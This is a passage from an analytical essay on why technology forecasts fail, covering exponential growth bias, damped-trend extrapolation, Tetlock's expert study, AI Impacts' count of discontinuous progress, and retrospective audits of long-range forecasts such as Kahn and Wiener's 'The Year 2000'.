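Several forecasters mistook a prototype for a finished product. Nuclear planners based their forecasts on subsidized reactors and fixed-price plants, and ICOT's engineers based theirs on machines that each existed in only a few copies. Driverless cars could handle most roads in demonstrations long before 2021, but a commercial service also has to handle the rare situations in which people get hurt.

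Costs that rise with scale are a separate problem because they don't show up in a cheap, successful prototype. They hurt nuclear power most. Forecasts for renewable hydrogen and carbon capture were also too optimistic about costs or growth.

Regulation and liability slowed some technologies that already worked. State regulators had almost guaranteed that utilities could recover the cost of a new power plant from their customers. Gielecki and Hewlett explain that when that arrangement collapsed, utilities became wary of plants that took as long to build as reactors. Liability mattered less for nuclear power, because Congress had limited it in 1957, but it is central for driverless cars. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company never recovered.

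The claim that funding rewards bold dates is harder to prove. A ministry is more likely to pay for a new generation of computers in ten years than for one at some unknown time, and investors probably treated carmakers the same way. The incentive can also distort later evaluations. Shapiro (1992), one of the outside experts invited to evaluate the Fifth Generation project, compared the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two ministry officials. One speaker after another praised the project and asked the ministry to keep ICOT going. Shapiro joined them, though he admitted that the project's applications had not shown logic programming to be superior.

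Financial incentives don't explain every forecast of a break, however. Hubbert worked for Shell when he forecast the decline of American oil production, and Shell had no obvious reason to welcome the forecast.

### When a late forecast still helps

Defenders of a failed forecast often say it was useful anyway, and sometimes they are right. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the plan the most valuable part, because writing it brought Japan's leading experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, credited the project with training top-level specialists and prompting Europe to start its own research program. Both men were evaluators at ICOT's closing events, so they may have been generous. But engineers trained in parallel computing did have a skill that the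 industry needed after 2005, so training can still be useful when a technology arrives late.

Sarma and colleagues apply a more general version of this argument to AI. Defense planners prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are. A forecast can suggest such an event even if its date is unreliable. This approach works when the preparation is fairly cheap and keeps its value, as research and training often do.

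The reply fails when someone has to commit to a quantity by a date. In 1973 French planners forecast that the country would use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used 303. The state utility, EDF, had ordered reactors to meet such forecasts and, unlike utilities in some other countries, cancelled none. The French energy group Global Chance blames this for lasting overcapacity, which it says held back renewable power and efforts to save electricity. The reactors also gave France very low-carbon electricity, but that was not why it had built so many so fast.

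It also fails when the forecast persuades people to stop doing something. If medical schools had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now be short of them and could not fix the shortage quickly, because radiologists take many years to train.

American planners made this kind of mistake with nuclear waste. When utilities built most of their reactors, planners assumed that spent fuel would stay on site only briefly before going to a central plant for reprocessing. Reprocessing never became an option, both for economic reasons and because it yields material for weapons. By the end of 1992, nearly 26,000 tonnes of spent fuel had piled up in pools and casks at the reactors. The government planned to open a permanent underground store in 1998, then in 2003, then in 2010. As of 2026, the country still has none.

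## Why panels forecast little change, and when they are right to

Official forecasters expected too much change in nuclear power and too little in solar power, so they don't always err in the same direction. But researchers have proposed several reasons why experts might expect too little change. Some of the evidence for these comes from experiments on students and members of the public, and some from the work of professional forecasters.

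### Misjudging exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, reports that people in the 1975 study used a constant growth factor that was far too small. If the true series was e^(bx), their guesses typically grew as if b were less than a fifth of its true value.

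For a quantity that grows by 30% a year, b is about 0.26, and a fifth of that means growth of only about 5% a year. If the quantity starts at 10, such a person would expect it to reach about 17 after ten years. The correct value is 138, and even linear extrapolation gives 40.

Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and later experiments found it too. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth in noisy data. In March 2020 Lammers and colleagues asked Americans online to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average estimates rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Their paper, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases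 support for social distancing*, reports that participants underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. In one experiment, 83% to 91% of participants estimating case numbers thought that others would guess too low, yet they showed the bias themselves. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that they did better when the researchers described growth by its doubling time. Logarithmic charts also help. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that estimates made with these charts were accurate for growth rates of around 31%.

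It is unclear how much of this applies to expert panels. Most of the people tested were students or members of the public. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, notes that the bias also appears among people with advanced training in mathematics. But the experiments test intuition, whereas an energy agency calculates its projections with a model. The bias may matter more when panelists answer a questionnaire intuitively.

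It also explains forecasts of falling costs poorly. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people misjudge exponential change much less when the series is decreasing, and that about a quarter of them then extrapolated correctly. The experts who underestimated the fall in solar costs did so even though those costs were a decreasing series.

### Outdated assumptions

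In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that a forecast's accuracy depended mainly on its core assumptions, and that forecasters often kept using assumptions after the data had contradicted them. He called this habit "assumption drag".

In Denmark, for example, two oil crises and the policies that followed slowed the growth of road traffic in the 1970s. Forecasters assumed the slowdown was permanent and adjusted their models to fit it. When its causes faded in the 1980s, traffic boomed and the forecasts proved inaccurate. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) attributes the errors to assumption drag and concludes that more realistic assumptions would improve forecasts more than better models would. But the forecasters first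 went wrong by trusting recent data too much. Following the latest figures would have helped them in the 1980s but misled them a few years earlier.

Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) measured how much assumptions matter to forecasts of German economic growth. They collected forecasts from several institutions, along with the underlying assumptions about such things as the oil price, the exchange rate and world trade, according to *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy* (2025). More than 75% of the squared forecast errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. If every assumption had been correct, the typical error would have fallen by about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.13%.

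This shows that wrong assumptions damage professional forecasts, but an assumption can be wrong without being out of date. An economist who fails to foresee an oil shock may have used the latest oil price. The International Energy Agency's solar projections fit Ascher's account more closely, because they rose significantly when the agency updated its assumptions about financing costs in 2020.

### Medians, model limits and ridicule

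Panels can also lose unusual views when they combine answers. Suppose seven of ten panelists forecast 40 and three forecast 138. The median is 40, as it would be if all ten had forecast 40, while the average is about 69. A committee that has to agree on a single text may lose the minority's view in a similar way.

Combining forecasts, however, usually makes them more accurate. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, cite seven studies in which the combined forecast of 4 to 79 experts had an error 12% smaller than the typical expert's. A panel's median can therefore be more accurate on average and still hide a serious possibility of a sharp change. Publishing the spread of answers along with the median avoids this. The AI panel that answered questions about the Millennium Prize problems published its spread, so readers could see how widely its experts disagreed.

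The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested that experts may also be cautious because they fear ridicule. Quartz reported that he compared offshore wind cost forecasts made in 2014 with actual costs and found that costs fell faster than any of the forecasts had predicted. That confirms the forecasts were too cautious but doesn't show that fear of ridicule was the cause.

The closest thing to a test compares meetings with Delphi questionnaires, which keep answers anonymous. According to a review that Armstrong and colleagues cite, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and no different in two. Anonymity may have helped people speak freely, but Delphi also lets them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Greater accuracy also doesn't mean bolder forecasts. RAND's 1964 Delphi panel was bold about fusion power.

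Way and colleagues suspected that growth limits and cost floors had made solar forecasts too pessimistic. A modeler can test this by removing those constraints and rerunning the old models. But growth limits can also improve a forecast. A cap on how fast reactors could spread would have made the Atomic Energy Commission's 1972 forecast much more accurate.

### The case for conservative forecasts

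Armstrong and colleagues argue that forecasters are not conservative enough. They derived 28 guidelines from the principle "be conservative" and found 105 papers that compared forecasts made with and without one of these guidelines. The evidence supported the guideline in 102 of those papers, and following a guideline reduced error by 31% on average.

"Golden Rule of Forecasting: Be Conservative" defines a conservative forecast as one consistent with everything already known about the situation and about forecasting methods. This replaced an earlier definition, a forecast that expects little change, because the evidence sometimes supports a large change. If a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade and investment, for instance, cutting its growth forecast would not be conservative.

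The two-fifths figure averages results for very different kinds of advice, such as finding similar past cases (a 57% reduction in error, from three papers) and using all the important variables (45%, from four). It therefore doesn't measure how much predicting a sharp change increases error. Reducing the trend in an unstable series lowered error by only 12% across eight papers, so ignoring that advice would raise error by about 14%.

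Critics accepted much of this advice but doubted that it works everywhere. *Is there a Golden Rule?* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) tested several methods on 998 monthly series. On series where the same methods kept performing well, a more flexible statistical method was about 35% more accurate than simpler ones. The paper concluded that the rule suits the average situation but has many exceptions. The reply, *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2015), conceded that the rule may not improve every forecast but argued that forecasters can still expect to gain by following it.

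Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, pointed to the importance of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues answered that forecasters should provide expected values and ranges, and that people who adjust a forecast for unusual events usually make it worse. This is reasonable advice for someone who orders stock every month, because the errors average out, but a government preparing for one possible disaster can't rely on errors averaging out.

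Whether a panel is right to forecast little change also depends on what counts as existing knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues cite an audit in which two of them found that the IPCC's forecasts of global warming violated 72 of 89 relevant forecasting principles. A climate scientist could reply that the physics of greenhouse gases is existing knowledge too, and a good reason to expect change.

### Tetlock's long study

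*Expert Political Judgment*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports the best-known test of experts against extrapolation. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions over nearly 20 years. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

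*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. Experts who used many kinds of information and doubted their own conclusions did better, and sometimes narrowly beat the algorithms. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than chance. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, individual forecasters also failed to beat a no-change forecast.

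Tetlock's study is strong evidence against trusting an expert's hunch over a simple extrapolation, but weaker evidence about technology, because its questions were about political and economic events. The three-way questions also don't measure the size of a surprise. An expert who considers growth above 3.25% unlikely gets the same score whether growth is 4% or 14%. Forecasts of solar power often got the direction of change right but its size badly wrong.

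More sophisticated statistical models did better in the study than predicting more of the same and, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, beat the experts by a wide margin. Tetlock rejects the idea that experts are useless. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says only that they know less than they think on some kinds of questions and struggle to beat very simple benchmarks on others.

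### How a damped trend works

A damped trend is a compromise between extending a trend and ignoring it. The statistician Everette Gardner worked on it for the US Navy, where he worried that forecasts of demand for spare parts were too high and left the Navy with excess stock. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, published the method. For h years ahead,

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) · slope,

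where the level is the current value with the noise smoothed out, the slope is the current yearly increase, and φ (phi) is usually a number between 0 and 1.

If φ is 0.8 and the slope is 10, the forecast rises by 8 in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The total gain approaches a limit of φ/(1 − φ) times the slope, which is 40 here. From a level of 100, the forecast is 127 after five years and 136 after ten, whereas a linear trend gives 150 and 200. A φ of 0 gives a no-change forecast, and a φ of 1 gives the linear trend.

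Forecasters normally estimate φ from the data. It is near 1 for a strong, steady trend and lower for an erratic one. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) shows that φ can also be read as the chance that the trend survives each further year. If φ is 0.8, the trend will last four more years on average, so the expected gain is four times the slope. A damped forecast can therefore be an average over futures in which growth stops abruptly at different times, even if nobody expects it to slow gradually.

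The same reasoning applies to exponential growth. Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and grows by 30% a year, with a 10% chance each year that growth ends for good. After ten years its expected value is about 70 and its median about 48. The most likely single outcome, with a 35% chance, is that growth continues for all ten years and the quantity reaches 138. If that happened, a panel that had published the median would look timid, even though it had judged the risk correctly.

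### The record in forecasting competitions

Since the early 1980s, Spyros Makridakis and other researchers have run competitions in which many forecasting methods predict the same data. Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the 1,001 series from the first competition. The series included 302 of company sales, 236 of industry sales, 319 of the wider economy and 114 of population. Most were monthly. The forecasts went up to 18 months ahead for monthly series, eight quarters for quarterly series and six years for yearly series.

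| Periods ahead | Average error, damped trend | Average error, linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |

Damping the trend helped most in longer-range forecasts, where linear trends tended to overshoot. But in a smaller sample analyzed by type, a damped trend did no better than a linear one on yearly data, because most of the yearly series had a strong trend and needed little damping.

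Gardner and McKenzie fitted their method to the 3,003 series from a later competition. The fitted model included damping for 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. The share that kept an undamped trend, calculated from their results by data type, was 29% or 43% for yearly series and 5% or 21% for monthly ones. Technology forecasts mostly use yearly data.

In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) calls the damped trend the most accurate single extrapolation method on average. He reports that it would have let the Navy cut its inventory by 7%, or $30 million, compared with the method it was using. But he admits that it may underestimate growth in series with strong trends.

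The competitions have two further limitations as evidence about technology. Their yearly forecasts went only six years ahead, while an energy outlook covers decades. They also mainly compared the damped trend with a linear one. A φ above 1 would give exponential growth, but Gardner and McKenzie thought this was probably too dangerous for an automatic method and left it out. The competitions show that even linear trends often project too much change in business data. They provide little evidence on whether to extend the exponential growth of a new technology.

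Stephen Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes* reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. According to Gardner's summary, forecasters mostly expected too much growth, and the largest errors came from forecasts of accelerating growth. Schnaars advised readers to damp any trend they were given. However, published forecasts of new products may be unusually optimistic, since dull forecasts attract less attention.

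### Testing the rule on real series

Armstrong and colleagues recommend damping a variable or unstable trend, but not a consistent long-term trend with strong causes that are likely to last. Their example of a consistent trend is Moore's law, which they take to be about computer performance. The two sides could therefore agree to damp noisy or slow series, and to extend steady exponential growth in full if its driver is known and still operating.

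American electricity is a good case for damping and renewable power a good case against it, while processor clock speed is harder to classify. The table applies each method to figures from the start of the period.

| Series | Start | No change | Damped, φ = 0.8 | Damped, φ = 0.9 | Linear | Exponential | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American generating capacity, 1972–2000 (GW) | 400 | 400 | 512 | 639 | 1,184 | 2,700 | 810 |
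| World renewable additions, 2015–2025 (GW a year) | 153 | 153 | 235 | 288 | 383 | 780 | 800 |
| Fastest Intel clock speed in 2005, fastest desktop chips in 2026 (GHz) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 13 | 110 | About 6 |

For electricity, the damped forecast with φ at 0.9 was the closest, but it was about a fifth too low. Exponential extrapolation was more than three times too high. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed long-term forecasts of American energy use and found that those made from 1950 to 1980 also tended to be too high for 2000. Koomey told Berkeley Lab that the forecasters had "underestimated the importance of unmodeled surprises".

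Damping would have been a serious mistake for renewables. With φ at 0.8, the damped forecast was less than a third of the outcome, not much better than the agency's own flat projection. A linear forecast was less than half of the outcome.

The rule is less helpful for choosing φ before the outcome is known. Electricity use had been growing by a fairly steady 7% a year, so a statistician in 1972 would probably have fitted a φ near 1 and forecast something like the linear figure. Growth in renewable additions was more erratic, so a forecaster going by noise alone would have damped renewables more than electricity, when electricity needed more damping.

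The competitions support using noise as a guide for the next few months or years. Over decades, it matters more whether the cause of the growth can continue. In 1972 a forecaster could have asked who would use 2,700 GW. The American population grew by about a third between 1972 and 2000, so each person would have needed about five times as much capacity. In 2015, by contrast, wind and solar still supplied a small share of the world's electricity, and more production was making solar panels cheaper.

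Dennard scaling, which drove clock speed, was better understood than the driver of either of these trends, but it needed ever lower voltages. By 2005 the voltage had nearly stopped falling, and growth in clock speed had already slowed from about 35% a year in the 1990s to 17%. A forecaster who applied the exemption for Moore's law to clock speed would have expected 110 GHz by now. The exemption would have worked well for the number of transistors on a chip, which didn't depend on the voltage in the same way.

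## Counting the cases: what base rates the record gives

A forecaster deciding how far to damp a trend needs to know roughly how often trends break. Solar power, clock speeds and genome sequencing can't show this, because people remember them for the surprise. Arguments about AI often depend on the same missing information. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes prominent debates about AI's future as largely philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change.

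### Three famous mistakes

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that confident denials by leading scientists deserve little trust. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues the same, using the same examples, in an essay on why human-level AI may come without a clear warning. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and in Ord's telling Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in 1942 his team ran the first reactor. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew in 1903.

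All three stories are less clear than they sound, and Ord gives many of the reasons in his footnotes. Rutherford's dismissal prompted Szilard's idea, though perhaps not by the next morning, and Rutherford may have been hiding what he thought. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%, and things with a 10% chance do happen. The evidence for Wright's forecast is his own recollection seven years later.

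This only partly defends the scientists. Most people who hear "remote possibility" assume a chance far below 10%, so Fermi's words would have misled an official who relied on them, even if his estimate was sound. If a public denial can provoke a rival into proving it wrong, that is another reason not to rely on denials.

The bigger problem is that nobody chose these examples at random. Anyone who searches a century of science for embarrassing forecasts will find three, whether experts are wrong 1% or 99% of the time, so finding them is almost no evidence about which figure is closer. The examples do prove that a leading expert's denial can be wrong, which may be all that Ord and Yudkowsky needed.

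A few cases can set a minimum rate if the whole set is small. If only 100 technologies have been as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies did. But somebody has to list the 100 first, without knowing which were surprises.

### Jumps worth a century of progress

The most thorough count of sharp changes is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group hoped to use the history of other technologies to estimate how likely AI is to advance suddenly, and it kept extending the study until 2020.

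They examined 38 trends, from the speed of crossing the Atlantic to the number of books produced in Western Europe. For each trend they collected dated records, and they measured each new record in years:

1. They fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the records so far and took the average yearly progress.
2. They worked out how many years of such progress the new record represented.
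3. They subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for a researcher to judge that the new record had plainly departed from it.

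Measuring jumps in years makes their size depend heavily on how fast the quantity was growing before. A century of progress multiplies a quantity by 2.7 at 1% a year and by about 250 billion at 30% a year, so a technology that is already improving fast will almost never make a large jump by this definition. Even the fall in sequencing costs after 2007, which left the old trend too high by a factor of more than 160, would not qualify. By October 2011 the cost was about 12 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the steepest single year put it only about six years ahead.

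How far ahead of its trend a technology appears also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. With British warships as a stand-in for all ships, it was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships' growth rate had itself been rising, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

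In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, who also ran the surveys of AI researchers, describes the ten events that produced large, robust jumps. They include nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile, two telegraph cables and an Egyptian pyramid. Several had little practical value. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. In the First World War, Germany used the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles high, mainly to frighten Parisians.

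AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in the other 22 trends. This is consistent with the fact that people can often break a record for one feature by sacrificing all the others. A researcher who picked more single-feature trends would have reported a higher rate of jumps simply because of that choice.

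Some of the jumps were also predictable. Grace points out that rockets had been improving faster than planes, and that any ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots. Someone who followed rockets could have forecast a sudden jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons that extrapolating from planes would have missed.

Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of even ten years' progress. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that, in Grace's account, a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to adopt the methods behind modern AI, was only a few years ahead of its trend. The AlexNet result is weak because the earlier trend covered only two years. A change can also be smooth on a graph and still catch people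 unprepared, as hospitals were in early 2020 when coronavirus cases followed a fairly smooth curve.

### One dataset, several rates

How often do large, robust jumps happen? AI Impacts' data give very different answers, depending on what one divides by.

| Measure | Result | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% | 38 trends, over however long the records ran |
| Jumps per year in an average trend | 0.1% | Each trend's own years, then averaged across trends |
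| Jumps per year, all trends pooled | 0.02% | All the years of all the trends added together |
| New records that were such jumps | 1.4% | Data points in an average trend |
| Progress that came from such jumps | 14% | All progress in an average trend |

The 32% comes from 12 of the 38 trends. It measures how often a technology's whole recorded history contains a large jump, so it is the wrong figure for planning the next ten years. A rate of 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade, is closer to what a planner needs.

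The two yearly rates differ because the trends' records differ so much in length. Suppose one trend has 100 years of records, another has 5,000, and each contains one jump. The rates are 1% and 0.02% a year, which average about 0.5%. Pooling the records gives two jumps in 5,100 years, or about 0.04% a year. In the actual data, 14 jumps at 0.02% a year imply about 70,000 years of records. Records of the tallest structures alone go back many thousands of years, and AI Impacts warns that such long stretches with poor data heavily influence the pooled rate. Most of the jumps it found came after 1800, so the earlier millennia without jumps are of little use for planning today.

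Even 1% a decade may be too high, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends with jumps. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). This gave them around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, about fifty of which they had still to investigate. Because of how they chose their trends, they treat their figures as a loose upper limit for similar trends.

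However, it is a limit only on jumps that meet their definition. A planner can be badly wrong about a trend that never makes a large jump, such as the cost of sequencing. Jumps of ten years or more, robust or not, occurred in 53% of the trends. Grace also saw a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, or 39%. After the invention of the printing press, for example, book production in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, although AI Impacts found no robust jump there. In 14 of the 15 trends, a sharp change in the rate coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that the growth rate may have changed too.

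An agency that follows 50 technology trends, each with a 1% chance of a large jump in the next decade, has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one jump if the chances are independent. In practice, jumps cluster. Four of the ten events came from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so a single invention may make several forecasts wrong at once without affecting the rest.

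The study led Grace to conclude in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". AI Impacts has called the chance of a large jump "quite low" for a technology about which one knows nothing in particular.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

One way to avoid picking trends for their jumps is to use a list someone else made. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, rated 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had a sudden jump in progress, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a big jump.

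Sempere then guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of the twelve as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That leaves four in 50, or 8%. To get a yearly rate, Sempere counted the years from 1750, or from a technology's beginning if that was later, to its first big jump. Leaving out printing, the average wait was 88 years, or about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. If about 10% of technologies ever jump, the rate for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year.

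This matches AI Impacts' yearly figure, but the two estimates are less independent than they look, because the guess that a third of the jumps would survive appears to come from AI Impacts' 32%. The average wait also covers only technologies that jumped, and converting it to a yearly probability assumes that a jump is equally likely every year.

A researcher who had worked on the AI Impacts study thought Sempere's approach reasonable but raised two problems, one suggesting that the 8% rate was too low and the other that it was too high. AI Impacts had already examined seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as big jumps, and had confirmed three of them. Three in seven is more than a third and would raise the 8% to about 10%. But some of Sempere's entries are whole fields, such as robotics, while others are single products, such as condoms. A field contains many trends, so it can easily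 contain a jump even if each trend rarely jumps. The true rate for a single trend may therefore be much lower. Sempere replied, correctly, that the two studies overlapped too little to conclude much from the comparison.

The ratings are also one person's opinion, formed mostly by reading Wikipedia articles. The entry on aviation calls the early pioneers "recklessly insane" and credits the Wright brothers with a big jump. The 18 technologies without a jump include perpetual motion machines, which are physically impossible. Another reader might classify several entries differently, and with only 50 entries, each change moves the rate by two percentage points.

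### How often forecasts come true

Counting jumps shows how often extending a trend fails, but not how often experts are wrong, since experts may see a jump coming or predict one that never arrives. Other researchers have therefore collected old forecasts and checked them.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods.

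The drop to 14% may not hold generally. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's colleagues on that study, later applied the same 30% rule to 423 forecasts of ten years or more, including forecasts of population, energy and the economy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports a success rate of about a third for forecasts of 10 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. One reason the rate didn't fall may be that the rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. The window for success is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and eighteen years wide for a thirty-year one.

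Forecasts of technology did about as well as the rest, with 47 successes out of 128, or 37%. Mullins calculated that random guesses at the dates would succeed 21% of the time. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 49% of the time and forecasts from expert opinion only 17%. This gap is weaker support for extending trends instead of asking experts than it appears, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single document, RAND's 1964 Delphi study, and the trend forecasts came from three others. The documents also covered different subjects, so Mullins was comparing documents and subjects as much as methods.

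Mullins also concludes that every method beats a random guess, but the statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Expert opinion scored lower than the random guesses, though the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The best-known collection of long-range forecasts is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), and fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time. The panel gave its highest grades to forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and some of its lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

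About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967. If so, Kahn and Wiener did better when they could extend an existing trend than when their forecasts required a break from one.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, compared Albright's result, about 45% correct, with Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They may not have meant a 90–95% chance of success, so Muehlhauser looked at the book's next list, of 25 less likely innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities from 17% to 83%.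 Anything strictly more likely than the second list must therefore have had a probability above 83%, far higher than Albright's 45%.

Muehlhauser adds that the 45% alone isn't enough to judge whether Kahn and Wiener were good forecasters. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline. It was presumably easier to predict that lasers would be useful in many applications by 2000 than to predict hibernation.

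Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable conclusion. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from 1990s publications, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. The average score was 76%. Under a looser standard, which counted forecasts that were at least half right, 81% passed. Under the loosest, 89% passed, but a forecast only had to point in a direction where research had advanced and was still active, so RAND's forecast of fusion power by 1986 would arguably pass too.

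The 76% is not comparable with Fye and colleagues' 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if any advanced country had a tested prototype, an experimental system in use or a product on sale by 2020, however early it had appeared. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would have failed if the technology had arrived in 2010. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". Their list also includes opposing forecasts, one that laser weapons would be able to shoot down aircraft from the air and another that no aircraft would carry them, so one of the two was bound to be right.

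Still, they found the same pattern as Albright. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing scored 87%, and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armor scored 65%. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. The pattern appears in three separate samples, so it is better supported than any of the overall success rates.

### Early, late or never

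Success rates alone don't show whether forecasters expect too little change. Albright reports only how many forecasts came true, as do Kott and Perconti, and Muehlhauser measures overconfidence. Fye and colleagues do report the direction of the errors, and found that forecasters were as likely to date an event too late as too early. Mullins found the same in the later sample.

That is weaker evidence against a general bias among experts than it seems, because one can only calculate how early or late an event was if it happened. In Mullins's sample, 236 of the 423 forecast events had happened. The comparison leaves out the other 187, many of which must be changes that were predicted but never came.

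RAND's 1964 panel, which supplied nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts, shows how much the choice of cases matters. Of the 58 developments in that group, 19 had happened, on average about six years sooner than the experts expected, and 39 had not happened at all. The experts look too cautious if we count only the 19 that happened, but far too bold if we count the 39 that didn't. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts expected the successful developments too late and also misjudged which ones would succeed.

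Fye and colleagues found that, in their sample, experts were the best source on whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were the best on when. The RAND panel does not fit the first part of this finding, so it is hard to say how far either finding applies to other panels.

All of these studies examine lists of forecasts, which include hits and false alarms but leave out changes that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others in their work, because an army that fails to anticipate a new weapon may meet it in a war. AI Impacts researchers, by contrast, found the jumps but did not check what experts had forecast beforehand, so experts may have anticipated some of them and missed others. To find out, somebody would have to look for forecasts made before each jump in the 38 trends.

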